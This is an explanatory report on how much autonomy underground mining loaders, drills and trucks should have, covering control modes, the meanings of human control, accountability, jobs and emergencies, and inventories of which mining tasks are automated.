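# How much autonomy underground mining machines should have, and the case for keeping people in control

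## Underground mining machines and their degrees of autonomy

Automated underground mining machines are loaders, trucks, drills and coal cutters that do some or all of their work with nobody on board. Codelco, Chile's state copper company, put the first semi-autonomous loaders into production at its El Teniente mine in 2004 (Ruiz-del-Solar, *The Road to the Mine of the Future*, 2025). More than 50 mines have installed such loaders since 2006, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) that draws on visits to ten mines in four countries. A remote operator still watches these loaders and usually drives them for part of each trip. Mining companies, manufacturers and safety researchers disagree about how much of the operator's work the machine should take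 over.

### The mine and its hazards

An underground mine is a network of narrow tunnels, which miners call drifts and crosscuts. They are dark, wet and often hot, and some lie three kilometres down, according to Marshall in *Mining Robotics*. El Teniente, in Chile, has more than 4,500 kilometres of tunnels and galleries, as Cambero and Kinosian report in *Chile's El Teniente mine partially suspends operations after fatal landslide*. Crews get new rock from a working face, the surface they are drilling, blasting or cutting.

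Two mining methods matter most for automation. In block caving, miners undercut a large body of ore and let gravity and the stresses in the rock break it up. The pieces sink to draw points, openings on a production level below, where loaders collect them. In longwall mining, which is used for coal, a cutting machine runs back and forth along a face that may be hundreds of metres long, under a row of movable roof supports that advance with the face.

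Driverless trucks in open pits navigate by precise satellite positioning and have radio coverage almost everywhere. Satellite signals do not reach underground tunnels, and radio there is patchy because rock obstructs the signal and the walls reflect it along several paths. Early driverless loaders therefore followed cables, reflective strips or light-emitting ropes that the mine had fitted along the tunnels. Later ones carry their own sensors and steer by a map, but the mine keeps changing. Every blast at a face lengthens a tunnel and leaves a new heap of rock, roadways wear and flood, and a loader with an outdated map can misjudge where the wall is. Dust is also a problem. At Northparkes, an Australian copper and gold mine, it built up on the loaders' cameras and scanners until the automation failed. The crews worked out a way to dump water on the lenses while the system's designers were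 still exploring on-board cleaning devices.

The same surroundings injure people. Rock falls from roofs and walls, and deep rock under stress can fail suddenly in a seismic event. Temperatures rise with depth. Drivers breathe diesel particulates, absorb vibration through the seat all shift, and have suffered head injuries when a loader's bucket caught the tunnel wall. Coal mines have the added hazards of dust and methane. On 6 May 2020, methane exploded at Grosvenor, an Australian coal mine, and seriously burned five people working at one end of the longwall, 390 metres underground.

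### The loader's cycle

The load-haul-dump machine (LHD, or loader) is a low, diesel-powered vehicle with a joint in the middle that lets it bend round corners. On larger models, the bucket holds more than ten tons. The machine repeats the same cycle all day, loading rock at a draw point, hauling it through the tunnels, dumping it and returning.

Loading takes judgement at nearly every step. On the approach, the driver sizes up the pile, lowers the bucket until its lip presses on the ground, and drives into the pile. The driver works the bucket into the rock by tilting and lifting it as the wheels push forward, then curls it back and reverses out. After giving the bucket a brief shake, the driver judges whether the load is big enough and goes in again if it is not. If there is a boulder, the driver may take that one rock instead of filling the bucket, or abandon the attempt if the rock is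 too big to lift.

Engineers have been trying for decades to automate filling a bucket with blasted rock. The forces between the bucket and the rock depend on the size of the pieces, the moisture that makes them stick together and the weight of the column of rock above. Ruiz-del-Solar notes that researchers have only statistical models of these forces, so nobody can calculate the bucket's path in advance, and simulation is a poor way to practice loading. Marshall points out that methods that work in soil or gravel may not work in blasted rock.

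Hauling, dumping and returning are much easier to automate because the loader repeats the same drive along the same tunnel many times a shift. Even so, an automated loader needs more clearance from the walls than one with a driver. One mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited gave up on automation because its levels branched off a tight spiral ramp. Drivers would force the loader round the turn, sometimes striking the wall, but the automated loaders stopped whenever they came too close to it.

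### Who gives the command

Ruiz-del-Solar has a compact way of writing down who is driving. At each moment t the machine receives one command:

u(t) = h_c(u_h(t), u_a(t), t)

Here u_h(t) is the operator's command (how much to steer or throttle, or whether to raise the bucket), u_a(t) is the command from the machine's own control system, and h_c is the rule that combines them. The subscript c stands for context, since the rule can change with the stage of the task, the surroundings or the operator's state, such as tiredness. In most modes the rule is simple.

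| Mode | What u(t) becomes | The loader's cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | u_h(t) | A driver in the cab does everything |
| Remote control | u_h(t) | A person within sight of the loader drives it by radio |
| Teleoperation | u_h(t) | A person elsewhere drives it through cameras and controls |
| Assisted teleoperation | A mix of u_h(t) and u_a(t), under a rule that designers set in advance | The person drives; the machine corrects or brakes |
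| Semi-autonomous operation | u_h(t) while loading, u_a(t) for the rest | The person fills the bucket remotely; the machine hauls, dumps and returns |
| Shared autonomy | A mix of u_h(t) and u_a(t), under the control system's direction | The machine attempts the whole cycle and asks for help when it fails |
| Supervised autonomy | u_a(t), until a person steps in | The machine does the whole cycle while a person watches |
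| Full autonomy | u_a(t) | The machine does the whole cycle and nobody watches |

Semi-autonomous operation is the commercial standard for loaders. The operator fills the bucket from a control room, switches the loader to autonomous mode and selects the next draw point. While the loader drives itself within a zone closed to people, the operator can turn to another machine.

Assisted teleoperation and shared autonomy both combine commands from an operator and a control system. In assisted teleoperation, the designers fix the rule for combining them, and the operator never stops driving. At Northparkes, for example, remote operators were damaging loaders against the walls of the draw points, so the designers used the laser scanners already on board to apply the brakes before a collision. Under shared autonomy, the control system determines during the work when a person comes in. In a loading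 system that Ruiz-del-Solar describes, the controller calls for an operator to position the loader if it cannot identify the rock pile, and to finish the dig if the bucket gets stuck. It then takes the machine back and weighs the load. A supervisor who sees something unsafe can also take over without waiting for a request.

Sources differ on how close the industry has come to supervised autonomy because they differ on how well loaders can dig on their own. Ruiz-del-Solar wrote in 2025 that no commercial system could load autonomously in block caving mines, or in sublevel stoping mines, where crews blast ore into large open chambers and loaders collect it from below. Yet in Mining Weekly's *Sandvik introduces AutoMine® AutoLoad 2.0 for improved autonomous bucket loading*, the manufacturer Sandvik promises "fully autonomous production loader cycles" and reports 8 percent more tons per hour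 from field tests with customers in Europe and North America. The two statements do not directly contradict each other, because Ruiz-del-Solar's covers only two mining methods, but Sandvik is reporting on a product it sells. A Sandvik product manager was a little more guarded in African Mining Market, where he said that mines need not worry about operator intervention during loading once they have created the loading profiles, which somebody still has to do. International Mining's *Sandvik launches AutoMine® Aura ‘first-of-its-kind’ automation platform* (2026) presents a newer platform that adds three-dimensional perception for loaders and also includes an interface from which a person supervises several machines.

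Full autonomy would remove the need for that person, though terms for the highest levels of autonomy are imprecise. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition of the international safety standard for these machines, defines a single autonomous mode, in which the machine performs all its safety-critical and mining functions without operator interaction. The operator may supply a destination but is "not needed to assert control". That definition covers a loader whether someone watches it constantly or nobody does. ISO replaced this edition with a second, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which it confirmed in 2024. At NIOSH, Nasarwanji (2022) makes a finer distinction between conditional automation, in which the machine is independent except in predefined conditions, and full automation, which has no exceptions.

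Marshall photographed a loader driving itself through a mine at Kvarntorp in Sweden in 2008. Driving down a clear tunnel is now routine, but researchers are still working on the exceptions in test mines. Luleå University of Technology's *Major step toward fully autonomous underground mining* (2026) describes trials, also at Kvarntorp, in which researchers tested mining vehicles with mixed traffic, blocked tunnels and simulated rockfalls.

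### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if the machine cannot complete its task without that person's decision or action, and on the loop if the machine acts unless that person intervenes. In every cycle, the operator of a semi-autonomous loader is in the loop during loading, because the bucket moves only on the operator's command, and then on the loop during the haul, because the loader will reach the dump point even if no one is watching the screen.

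Work stops if a person in the loop looks away, but it continues, along with any mistake in it, if a person on the loop does. A person on the loop is therefore useful only if they notice the mistake, understand it and can act before the machine has finished making it.

The label also depends on the size of the task. The operator is on the loop during a single haul but in the loop over a whole shift, because the loader can't continue until the operator assigns its next draw point. A manufacturer can therefore be right to call a machine's cycle fully autonomous, and a mine manager can also be right to say that people direct the operation.

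Human command also does not have to exclude the machine entirely. In a 1989 reference model for mine automation, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, Albus and colleagues wrote that the sharing of command "need not be all or none". They wanted the operator to be able to slow the machine, back it up, stop it or replace its plan at any time. They also wanted some safety and fault-protection functions to stay active even when the operator had taken complete control. Read strictly, that second requirement means that u(t) should never be purely u_h(t).

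### Danger and control

The formula does not include the person's location. Manual driving and teleoperation both reduce to u_h(t), although a manual driver sits under the rock and a teleoperator may be in an office in a distant city. Teleoperation takes people out of danger while leaving them in full control. An operator can also hand over most of the control and remain in danger. At one metal mine in the report by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the drill is programmed to bore the whole pattern of holes in the face by itself, but its operator stays underground beside it because the ground is unpredictable and the automation cannot handle all of it.

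Moving people out of a hazardous place does not by itself justify removing their authority over the machine. Staff at another mine told the two researchers about a rock fall that buried and destroyed a drill while it was running autonomously. The incident is a good argument for keeping the cab empty, but people would have been just as safe if someone had been guiding the drill from a distance.

People still work in a mine after a machine is automated. According to Ruiz-del-Solar, they inspect the area around an automated operation, bring in and install the equipment, keep it supplied, remove it and check the result. Automation usually moves people from the work zone to a safer one. On the longwalls, for example, it has moved two miners of a crew to a control room on the surface, while most of their colleagues still work underground, in less hazardous spots than before.

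Driverless loaders on the production levels of the El Teniente mine do not protect the people building the next part of the mine. On 31 July 2025 a seismic event there triggered a rock burst, a violent failure of stressed rock, that killed six contract workers, according to The Straits Times' *Chilean copper miner Codelco, contractors fined after deadly mine collapse* (2026). The first victim Codelco named worked for a contractor on the Andesita project, according to Radio Universidad de Chile's *Tragedia en El Teniente* (2025). Andesita is part of the mine's expansion.

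Chile's mining regulator, Sernageomin, attributed the deaths only partly to the rock. In a May 2026 report, summarized in La Tercera's *Accidente fatal en El Teniente* (2026), it found that seismic activity had exceeded the mine's own operating limits and that nobody had restricted access, evacuated workers or halted the work. Codelco disputes some of the technical conclusions. Labour inspectors had separately faulted the company for lacking a complete written procedure for deciding to stop work in response to seismic warnings. If the regulator is right, the failure was in a human decision about where people should be, and even a fully autonomous loader does not make that decision.

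### What is in dispute

Few people defend keeping a driver under unstable rock when a control room would do, but there is disagreement about which other tasks machines should take over. The case for automating hauling is largely settled, but the case for automating digging is not, and people still do most of the other jobs in a caving mine by hand. There is also disagreement about how far automation should go. Ruiz-del-Solar offers shared autonomy as an alternative where full autonomy is out of reach, whereas the Luleå researchers treat full autonomy as the goal. A mine that stops short of full autonomy has to work out how many loaders one person can supervise, through which cameras and alarms, and with how much time to react. Before it removes that person, it needs proof that the machine fails rarely enough without supervision. It is unclear what would count as proof when so many of the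 performance figures come from the companies that sell the machines.

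## What mine operators and researchers mean by human control

Companies that automate mines usually promise to keep people involved, often in the same words. Komatsu (2026) advertised its driverless trucks at Boliden's Aitik, an open-pit copper mine in northern Sweden, as "keeping people at the center of operations". The phrase also appears in Global Mining Review's *Reframing mining automation* and in the title of *Underground automation’s next era will keep people at the centre* (2026), by Steve Schafrik, a professor of mining engineering at the University of Kentucky. Since the trucks at Aitik are driverless, being at the centre must mean something other than driving.

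Technical terms are not used much more consistently. *Taking a step into the robotic future*, a magazine article by Hiltz from about five years ago, uses "humans in the loop" both for systems in which people actively make decisions and for robots that work alone and ask for help only when something unexpected happens.

### Four claims in one phrase

People who defend human control may mean presence, where people continue to work at the mine, or supervision, where a person watches the machines and can step in. They may mean decision-making, where a person makes the choices that lives depend on, such as when to fire a blast, whether to evacuate a level, and when to let crews back in after a seismic event. They may also mean accountability, where a person or a company answers for the outcome.

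Each of these can exist without the others. A mechanic changing a loader's tyre underground is present but controls nothing. An operator in a distant city can stop the loader without ever visiting the mine. A person who supervises the machine is "on the loop", while a person who makes decisions for it is "in the loop". Accountability requires neither role, since a mine manager can answer for a haul that no one watched.

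Public statements help show which of these things a speaker wants. A chief executive is a reliable source on what the company intends, but not on what robots will be able to do in ten years. Nearly everyone who speaks on the subject also has a company, product or research programme to promote.

### Stewart and Nel

At the Mining Indaba, an industry conference in Cape Town, in February 2026, a reporter asked Beyers Nel, the chief executive of Harmony Gold, whether humanoid robots could eventually replace the people who drill rock in South Africa's deep mines. Nel answered "100%", as Stoddard reports in *AI, automation and robots will have a seismic impact* (2026). Harmony can have thousands of people underground at a time, and its Mponeng mine, the deepest in the world, is about four kilometres deep. Nel wants to get these people out of danger. Richard Stewart of Sibanye-Stillwater, another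 South African mining company, disagreed. He said that AI should help people do their jobs better, not replace them, and that he did not foresee humanoid robots coming in.

Stewart and Nel disagree about human presence, but their examples of who makes decisions run counter to their positions. Stewart described AI cameras that keep miners out of a high-risk area unless they are wearing their protective equipment correctly. The miner keeps the job, but the camera system decides whether the miner may go in. Nel described a system that gathers millions of data points from Harmony's mines and prints details of current conditions for every miner who goes underground, leaving the miner to judge what to do with the information.

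Neither executive said who would command a drilling robot. Nel gave no date for the "100%", so nothing that happens soon could prove it wrong. Stewart made a forecast about humanoid robots and also gave a view on how companies ought to treat people, and a successful robot would disprove only the forecast.

### Supervisors at a distance

Schafrik's position is clearest in *How robotics and automation are building the mine of the future*, an August 2026 article he wrote with Brad Baillio of Epiroc, a mining equipment manufacturer. They argue that automation spares people from driving the same haul route for ten or twelve hours and lets them supervise operations, manage fleets or support maintenance instead. Many would do this from control centres away from the mine. The supervision they describe doesn't require people to be on site, and they point out that many processing plants already run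 with very few people there.

In his October commentary, Schafrik also predicts that underground automation will combine the consistency of machines with human judgement. How much control this leaves people depends on which judgements they keep. Choosing the next draw point and ordering an evacuation both take judgement, and a mine could automate the first while leaving the second to people.

Both men have a stake in automation. Baillio's employer sells it, and Schafrik's university is taking part in a federal programme to develop AI-driven mining systems, according to University of Kentucky's *UK selected to help advance DOE ‘Mine of the Future’ initiative*. They have little reason to understate what the machines can do, which makes their expectation that supervisors will remain somewhat credible. Their assurance that workers will move into better jobs is less credible, because a seller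 would want a nervous workforce to hear it.

Gernot Loidl of the University of Leoben in Austria distinguishes controlling a mine from being in it. In *Do we still need humans to work in mines?*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, he calls full autonomy "far too risky" with today's technology and probably with that of the next few years. But he thinks people could soon drill, blast, load and haul entirely by remote control from the surface. He would also accept having a person load the truck remotely and the truck then drive itself. People would still run the mine, but from a control room on the surface or further away.

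Loidl thinks remote control could also be used for exploration, sampling, monitoring ground stability and even repairing machines in the short to medium term. Ruiz-del-Solar expects people to keep doing most maintenance and repair inside the mine. He compares mining machines to a robot vacuum cleaner, which cleans a room on its own but needs someone to carry it upstairs, open doors, empty the dust and repair it. If Ruiz-del-Solar is right about repairs, Loidl's mine would still need a crew underground.

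Ruiz-del-Solar calls his own proposal "autonomous collaborative mining". It includes supervision and shared autonomy, but it would also replace today's fixed autonomous zones with boundaries between people and machines that move as the work moves. Augmented-reality displays would guide people through unfamiliar tasks such as repairs. Ruiz-del-Solar wants people at a safe distance from dangerous areas, which doesn't require removing everyone from the mine. He presents this as a concept that engineers have yet to develop, and stresses that new safety procedures must be in place before people and machines are brought closer together.

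Ruiz-del-Solar's argument for involving people rests mainly on what robots cannot yet do, and Loidl expects a fully autonomous mine in a few decades. Neither argues that people should keep control of a machine that no longer needs them. Ruiz-del-Solar also cites a lesson from an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that the human teammate often limited a team's performance. He takes this to show how important people are, but it could also be a reason to give them less to do.

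### The zero-entry mine

Ruiz-del-Solar uses "zero-entry" to describe a mine where nobody has to enter the site. Suppliers sometimes use a weaker standard. *Towards zero-entry mining* (2026), Canadian Mining Journal's interview with Sandvik's vice-president for automation, David Hallett, opens with the question of how close mining is to routinely removing people from active production areas. A mine could meet that standard while mechanics and construction crews still worked elsewhere underground.

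The case for removing everyone from a mine is strongest at great depth. Andrew Petruska of the Colorado School of Mines told Hiltz that South Africa would probably do it first, because its mines are approaching depths where people cannot survive, and good ore lies further down. Hiltz adds that a mine without people would need no vehicle cabs or lunch rooms and could run its fans much lower. Many of these savings come only when the last person leaves, because even one mechanic needs breathable air and an escape route.

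There is also evidence that removing people improves safety, though it comes mostly from surface mines. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a white paper from the Universities of Queensland and Pittsburgh, reports that autonomous trucks have demonstrably reduced collision risks at surface mines. Taking operators off drill rigs also spares them dust and vibration.

A zero-entry mine has nobody underground, but how much control people have over the machines can vary. In Loidl's remote-controlled mine, nobody would be underground and people would command most of the machines. Mart Noorma of the robotics company Milrem told Hiltz that the cheapest way to protect people from robots is to tell them not to go where the robots work. He also said that nobody wants a system in which people cannot intervene at any point.

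Engineers have dreamt of fully automated longwalls since the 1950s, according to *Unfolding longwall automation* (Rowland, 2025). About five years ago, Petruska thought fully automated underground mines might be 15 to 20 years away. Goddard (2025), writing for the mining software company Hexagon in *From machines to mindsets*, expects full automation to become a "non-negotiable standard" for new mines. State-owned Coal India also plans to move towards autonomous mining. For now, though, it is testing bulldozers that an operator drives by remote control from within sight of the machine, according to IANS's *Coal India makes radical shift to smart mining operations*.

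### End-to-end autonomy at Copper One

Mariana Minerals, an American start-up, has gone further than most in saying it wants people out of the decisions. It bought Copper One, a copper mine and refinery in Utah, in late 2025 and announced in April 2026 that mining would restart that month after a pause of more than a year. Its chief executive, Turner Caldwell, said in a company press release that the primary goal was "fully-autonomous mining operations". The mine is an open pit, and its driverless trucks navigate partly by satellite positioning, so success there would prove little about driverless loaders underground.

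Caldwell writes in *Copper One* that a mine and its refinery require thousands of decisions a day, and that results vary from shift to shift because people make those decisions by intuition from scattered data. Mariana's software is meant to choose drill patterns, truck routes and how to blend ore, and to learn from the results. Caldwell wants to drive human-in-the-loop operations "to near zero".

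In the same essay, however, Caldwell keeps engineers, geologists and operators to check the software's models, monitor the operation and do the essential tasks that are hard to automate. A second release from Mariana Minerals (2026), about autonomous drills from Sandvik, describes operators overseeing fleets of machines "while maintaining operational oversight". Caldwell would keep some of the people but take away most of the commands, which is nearly the reverse of Loidl's plan to take people out of the mine and leave them in command of most of the machines.

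Caldwell's best evidence comes from a mine that kept people in the loop. He cites Garpenberg, an underground mine in Sweden, where 13 years of automation and remote control brought higher productivity and fewer injuries. But he also gives Garpenberg as an example of remote-controlled and semi-autonomous operation, and complains that mines automated this way still rely heavily on human-in-the-loop control. The results therefore support automation with people in the loop at least as well as they support removing them.

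Caldwell's own forecasts are bolder. He expects autonomy to cut mining costs by 40 to 50 percent and refining costs by 30 percent, according to a Forbes interview cited in Realtid's *Här byggs världens första gruva med AI och robotar*. He made these forecasts while building Mariana, which needs investors. Andreessen Horowitz, which republished his essay in its newsletter, led an earlier funding round, and in August 2026 the company raised another $310 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to *Mariana Minerals raises $310m to run AI mines in the US* (Dina, 2026).

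Workers now enter blast zones to clear debris, guide drill rigs and measure the depth of the holes. The explosives company Dyno Nobel has built a prototype to coordinate these jobs autonomously from one control centre and will try it at Copper One, Canadian Mining Journal reports. Dyno Nobel plans to finish a staged release by mid-2027 but has announced no results yet. A mine could keep everyone out of the blast zone and still require a person to give the order to fire.

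The table shows what each speaker would do with three of the four kinds of human control. A dash means the speaker did not address that kind.

| Speaker | Presence | Supervision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart | Keep | – | – |
| Nel | End for rock drilling | – | – |
| Schafrik | Reduce | Keep | Keep human judgement |
| Loidl | End for the main tasks, and later for others | Keep | Keep for most tasks |
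| Ruiz-del-Solar | Keep, at a safe distance | Keep | Share with the machine |
| Caldwell | Keep for tasks that are hard to automate | Keep | Reduce to near zero |

The table has no column for accountability because mine operators and researchers hardly mention it in their statements. It is also one of the few reasons for human control that would still apply if robots improved.

### Accountability

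If someone dies, a person or a company has to answer for it, because a machine cannot give evidence at an inquest, pay compensation or go to prison. It is unfair to hold people accountable for something they had no power to change. On this argument, whoever is accountable must have real control, which means enough information, time and authority to change what happens.

The main reply is that companies are already held responsible for equipment that nobody is controlling at the time. When a ventilation fan fails, investigators ask who chose it, who maintained it and who approved it for use. They could ask the same about an autonomous loader. Someone would then be accountable for the decision to put the loader into service, and nobody would have to watch a screen just so that there was a person to hold responsible.

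This works well enough for the company but less well for the individual. For a supervisor assigned to several loaders, this kind of supervision is worse than none, because they may take the blame for a collision they had two seconds to notice. The managers who decided how many loaders one person should watch may escape scrutiny.

Chile's mining regulator blamed the deaths at El Teniente partly on a failure to restrict access or stop work, which suggests that accountability requires a person to make those decisions. That person must have the authority to make them and know that they have it, and mining law in many countries already makes a manager responsible. This accountability does not require the person to be underground or to steer a loader.

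### Local knowledge of the ground

Rock differs from one mine to the next and sometimes from one blast to the next. Sebnem Duzgun of the Colorado School of Mines told Hiltz that nobody ever fully understands the geology behind a roof fall, and that people with knowledge and experience should therefore make the judgement calls. Even Caldwell partly agrees, writing that what works at one site with one type of rock does not work at another.

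Local conditions affect even routine measurements. Luleå University of Technology's *Automation is changing more than just mining machines* (2026) describes a thesis by Muhammad Tariq on the common practice of estimating the iron content of ore from the weight in a loader's bucket. Tariq found that the size of the broken rock, how full the bucket was and the type of machine also affected the estimate. An operator who knows that one draw point yields coarse rock can allow for it, but software can do so only if someone has measured the effect there.

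The best reply is that people can learn about conditions underground without being there. Harmony already sends its miners a printed account of conditions, and Loidl expects geologists to investigate the ground remotely. Some mines are nevertheless easier to run from a distance than others. In a video from the Australian Academy of Science's *Making mining safer with automation*, a speaker from Northparkes calls the mine a perfect place to test new technology because its geology and workforce are very stable. In a conference paper on moving block caves to remote production, Mowen and Millane draw on attempts that went well and others that went badly, and call it essential to establish practices that prepare the mine for the change.

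Local knowledge is a good reason to let people who know the ground make decisions about it, but it requires them to be underground only where instruments miss something, such as the hollow sound of loose rock when a miner taps it with a bar. A bigger problem may come later, because many of today's remote operators learned the ground by working in it, while their successors may know it only through screens. A mine that values this knowledge would have to keep sending some people underground to learn it, even if their work no longer required them to be there.

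### Jobs and consent

The companies that favour automation contradict one another about jobs. *Unearthing AI's real value in African mining* (2026), a Mail & Guardian opinion piece that promotes Siemens's work in mining, forecasts that technology will automate 35 percent of South African mining jobs by 2035 and that half of all roles will need significantly less human interaction. Yet an article in Global Mining Review calls the fear of job losses "an outdated narrative". Siemens sells automation, so its percentages deserve little trust, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of jobs at stake.

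Whether machines take jobs that people want depends partly on where the mine is. Copper One closed in 2024 partly because its previous owner could not recruit enough people to a remote site, and Realtid reports that a lack of truck drivers was decisive. Caldwell says that more than 200,000 American mine workers will retire this decade, while fewer than 400 mining engineering students graduate each year. Driverless trucks in Utah may therefore be doing work that nobody wanted. In South Africa, where unemployment is very high and one wage often supports an extended family, a drilling robot would take work that people badly need.

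Someone who wants to protect those jobs is defending presence underground, or simply employment. A rule that a person must approve every blast would not help them if one person in Johannesburg could do it for ten mines. One reply is that a job is a poor reason to keep someone under dangerous rock. South African mines recorded 42 deaths in 2024, down from 484 in 1994, and the industry's Minerals Council says 42 is still too many. Companies can offer retraining and control-room work instead, but they may not retrain the drillers they displace, and the control room may be in another city.

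Consent is separate from the number of jobs. A town may have put up with a mine's dust, noise and water use because the mine employed its people. If the company then automates the work, it changes that bargain and arguably owes the town a new one. It could offer a share of the revenue or more local purchasing, neither of which involves human control of machines. The need for consent is, however, a reason to give workers and residents a say before the machines arrive.

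People who still work near the machines have a stronger claim, because the machines can hurt them. Mike Campigotto, whose company SafeSight makes survey drones for mines, told Hiltz that a partly automated drone can fly around people without anyone building shelters or clearing the area, because its operator can redirect it or shut it off at any moment. Here human control makes it acceptable for people to be nearby. Campigotto sells the drones, so people who work near them might want to test whether the operator can stop them. Miners might also want to check the promises of safer and more rewarding work, which so far come from manufacturers, executives and professors, who cannot consent on the miners' behalf.

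### Emergencies

Underground emergencies include fires, rock bursts and mud rushes, in which wet broken rock suddenly pours out of a draw point. Trained people close by can fight a fire, free a trapped colleague and improvise when the plan fails, tasks that few people would want to rely on a loader to do.

Supporters of the zero-entry mine can answer that most of this work is needed only because people are underground. A mud rush that buries an unoccupied loader costs money, but the mine can wait until the ground is safe to recover it, and losing the loader would be better than sending in a crew to save it.

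That answer holds only if the mine is empty. Ruiz-del-Solar notes that people regularly enter autonomous zones to clear blocked draw points and break up large rocks. As automation reduces the rest of the workforce, someone injured on such a visit may have fewer colleagues near enough to help. Drones can inspect an area before people enter, and Loidl's team tested autonomous ones for this in hazardous areas, but carrying an injured person out of a tunnel is a much harder task.

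Rescuers therefore have to stay within reach for as long as anyone else goes in, which is a valid argument for human presence. People on the surface can decide when to evacuate and when to return, since they may see the seismic readings sooner than a crew at the face and are in no danger.

### Dependence on a vendor

A mine that uses a manufacturer's software to drive its vehicles depends on that manufacturer to keep the software working. Ruiz-del-Solar, who works at a university research centre, complains that autonomous mining vehicles lack common standards, which makes it hard for anyone but the manufacturers to develop new modules for them. If the manufacturer raises its prices, drops the product or ships a faulty update, a mine with no trained drivers has few other ways to run its vehicles.

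Caldwell similarly complains that full automation usually means custom work by outside companies, slow communication with the staff on site, and a wait that can exceed a decade. His solution is for Mariana to own the software that coordinates everything. Even so, Copper One relies on Pronto for its driverless trucks, Sandvik for its drills and Boston Dynamics for its patrol robots, and may add Dyno Nobel for blasting.

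Keeping a person at the controls does not remove this dependence, because a teleoperated loader also runs on the manufacturer's software. Open interfaces and better contracts would do more to reduce it. Capable people at the mine also help, like the Northparkes crews who dealt with the dusty lenses themselves. Drivers lose their skill if they never drive, so a mine that wants a manual fallback has to schedule practice for them. These measures give the mine more control over its supplier, but a company that wrote and maintained its own software could have that control even if its operators made no decisions.

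## Which mining tasks are automated and which are not

People still do most underground mining work on site, often at the controls of a powered machine. The most detailed inventory of this work covers block caving and panel caving, a variant in which miners undercut the ore strip by strip. Salvador, Mascaro and Ruiz-del-Solar presented it at a mining conference in 2020, and Ruiz-del-Solar used it again in 2025. Of the 59 operations they listed, six were autonomous, eight were done by remote control and 45 were manual.

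### The 59 operations

Five of the six automated operations move rock. Loaders haul ore along the production level and dump it into ore passes, steep shafts that lead to the level below. Trains, conveyor belts and trucks carry it away from there. The sixth operation is ventilating new tunnels.

Remote operators do the eight teleoperated jobs. They fill the loaders' buckets at the draw points and use loaders to clear broken rock from new tunnels. They also run fixed rock breakers, which are hydraulic hammers that smash boulders, on the production level, at the ore passes and on the transport level. The other three jobs are cleaning new tunnels, the tunnels around the ore passes and the roadways.

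| Stage of the work | Operations | Manual | Remote control | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving horizontal tunnels | 24 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Installing data networks | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical shafts | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Undercutting the ore | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Production level | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ore passes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Transport from the ore passes | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
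| Support | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Supply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 45 | 8 | 6 |

Ten of the 14 automated and teleoperated operations belong to the three stages that move ore from the draw point out of the mine. Those stages contain only one manual operation. Of the other 48 operations, which build the mine and keep it running, 44 are manual, including all four that install the data networks driverless machines depend on.

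*Evaluación de automatización de operaciones unitarias en minería subterránea* (2020), a University of Chile thesis, appears to describe the same exercise. It first breaks the work into operations and grades how automated each one is. It then estimates what level of automation each could reach within a given number of years, how exposed the workers are, and how far automation would reduce that exposure. Finally, it selects the most promising candidates by weighing cost against gains in production, cycle time and safety.

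The inventory counts every operation equally, so a job that occupies two people for an hour a week counts as much as one that occupies a whole crew every shift. It therefore can't show what share of working hours or tonnage machines handle. It covers only caving mines, and because it looks at automation worldwide, a particular mine may have automated much less. It also has no category for partly automated work. Face drilling is on neither the list of six nor the list of eight, although some drill rigs already bore a whole pattern of holes by themselves.

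The researchers also gave the operations a risk index, which was high for 43, medium for one and low for 14. Those figures add up to 58, so one operation is missing, and the published percentages are also based on 58. Ruiz-del-Solar does not list which operations fall into which class, but at least 29 of the manual ones must be high-risk, because only 14 operations are automated or teleoperated.

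### How many machines and mines

By 2022, mines had 183 installations of autonomous and semi-autonomous equipment, according to a count by Lynas and colleagues cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick. Australia had 44 percent of them and Canada 16 percent. The most common types were driverless trucks at surface mines and semi-autonomous loaders underground. Lynas and colleagues relied on public reports, so they would have missed any unreported automation.

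More recently, Robarts (2025), in *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, reports that GlobalData, a market research company, was tracking almost 300 mines with autonomous equipment. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 183 to calculate a growth rate, because the 183 are installations, which are fleets rather than mines, and GlobalData includes machines that are only ready for automation.

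GlobalData's *Development of Tele-remote and Autonomous Equipment in the Global Underground Mining Sector* (2023) estimated that just over 1,000 underground loaders and trucks were autonomous or teleoperated. Mining Technology reported an estimate of 1,145 from another edition, and *Global Underground Mining Tele-remote and Autonomous Equipment Development Analysis Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at 1,243. These totals exclude machines that a person drives by radio from within sight.

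Active underground mines had 20,085 loaders and trucks at the end of 2025, according to GlobalData's *Global Underground Mining Equipment* (2025). About 6 percent of them were therefore teleoperated, autonomous or automation-ready. The share that regularly runs without a driver must be smaller, since an automation-ready truck may still have someone in the cab.

Estimates of automation across the whole industry depend heavily on definitions. Robarts puts it at less than 1 percent of key machines in 2020 and 4.2 percent in 2025, for surface and underground mines together. Yet a 2021 review by Cucuzza, which Ruiz-del-Solar cites, described about 3 percent of all mobile mining equipment as truly autonomous.

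Automation is much more widespread on the surface than underground. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* counts 5,684 autonomous or automation-ready trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. More than half the underground machines in the 2025 count were in Australia and Canada. None of these counts includes underground drills, roof bolters or longwall equipment, so the evidence for those tasks comes from site visits, trials and manufacturers' announcements.

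### Moving rock

An automated loader hauling ore uses laser scanners and a map of the tunnel to track its position, its distance from the walls and any obstacles. Its control system sets the speed, steers and brakes, and dumping adds one movement at a fixed place. If the loader loses its position or meets an obstacle, it can stop, and the mine loses a little production. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that the Finch diamond mine in South Africa was using automated trucks and semi-autonomous loaders by 2006. They describe Syama, a gold mine in Mali with autonomous drills, loaders and trucks, as perhaps the most fully automated underground mine.

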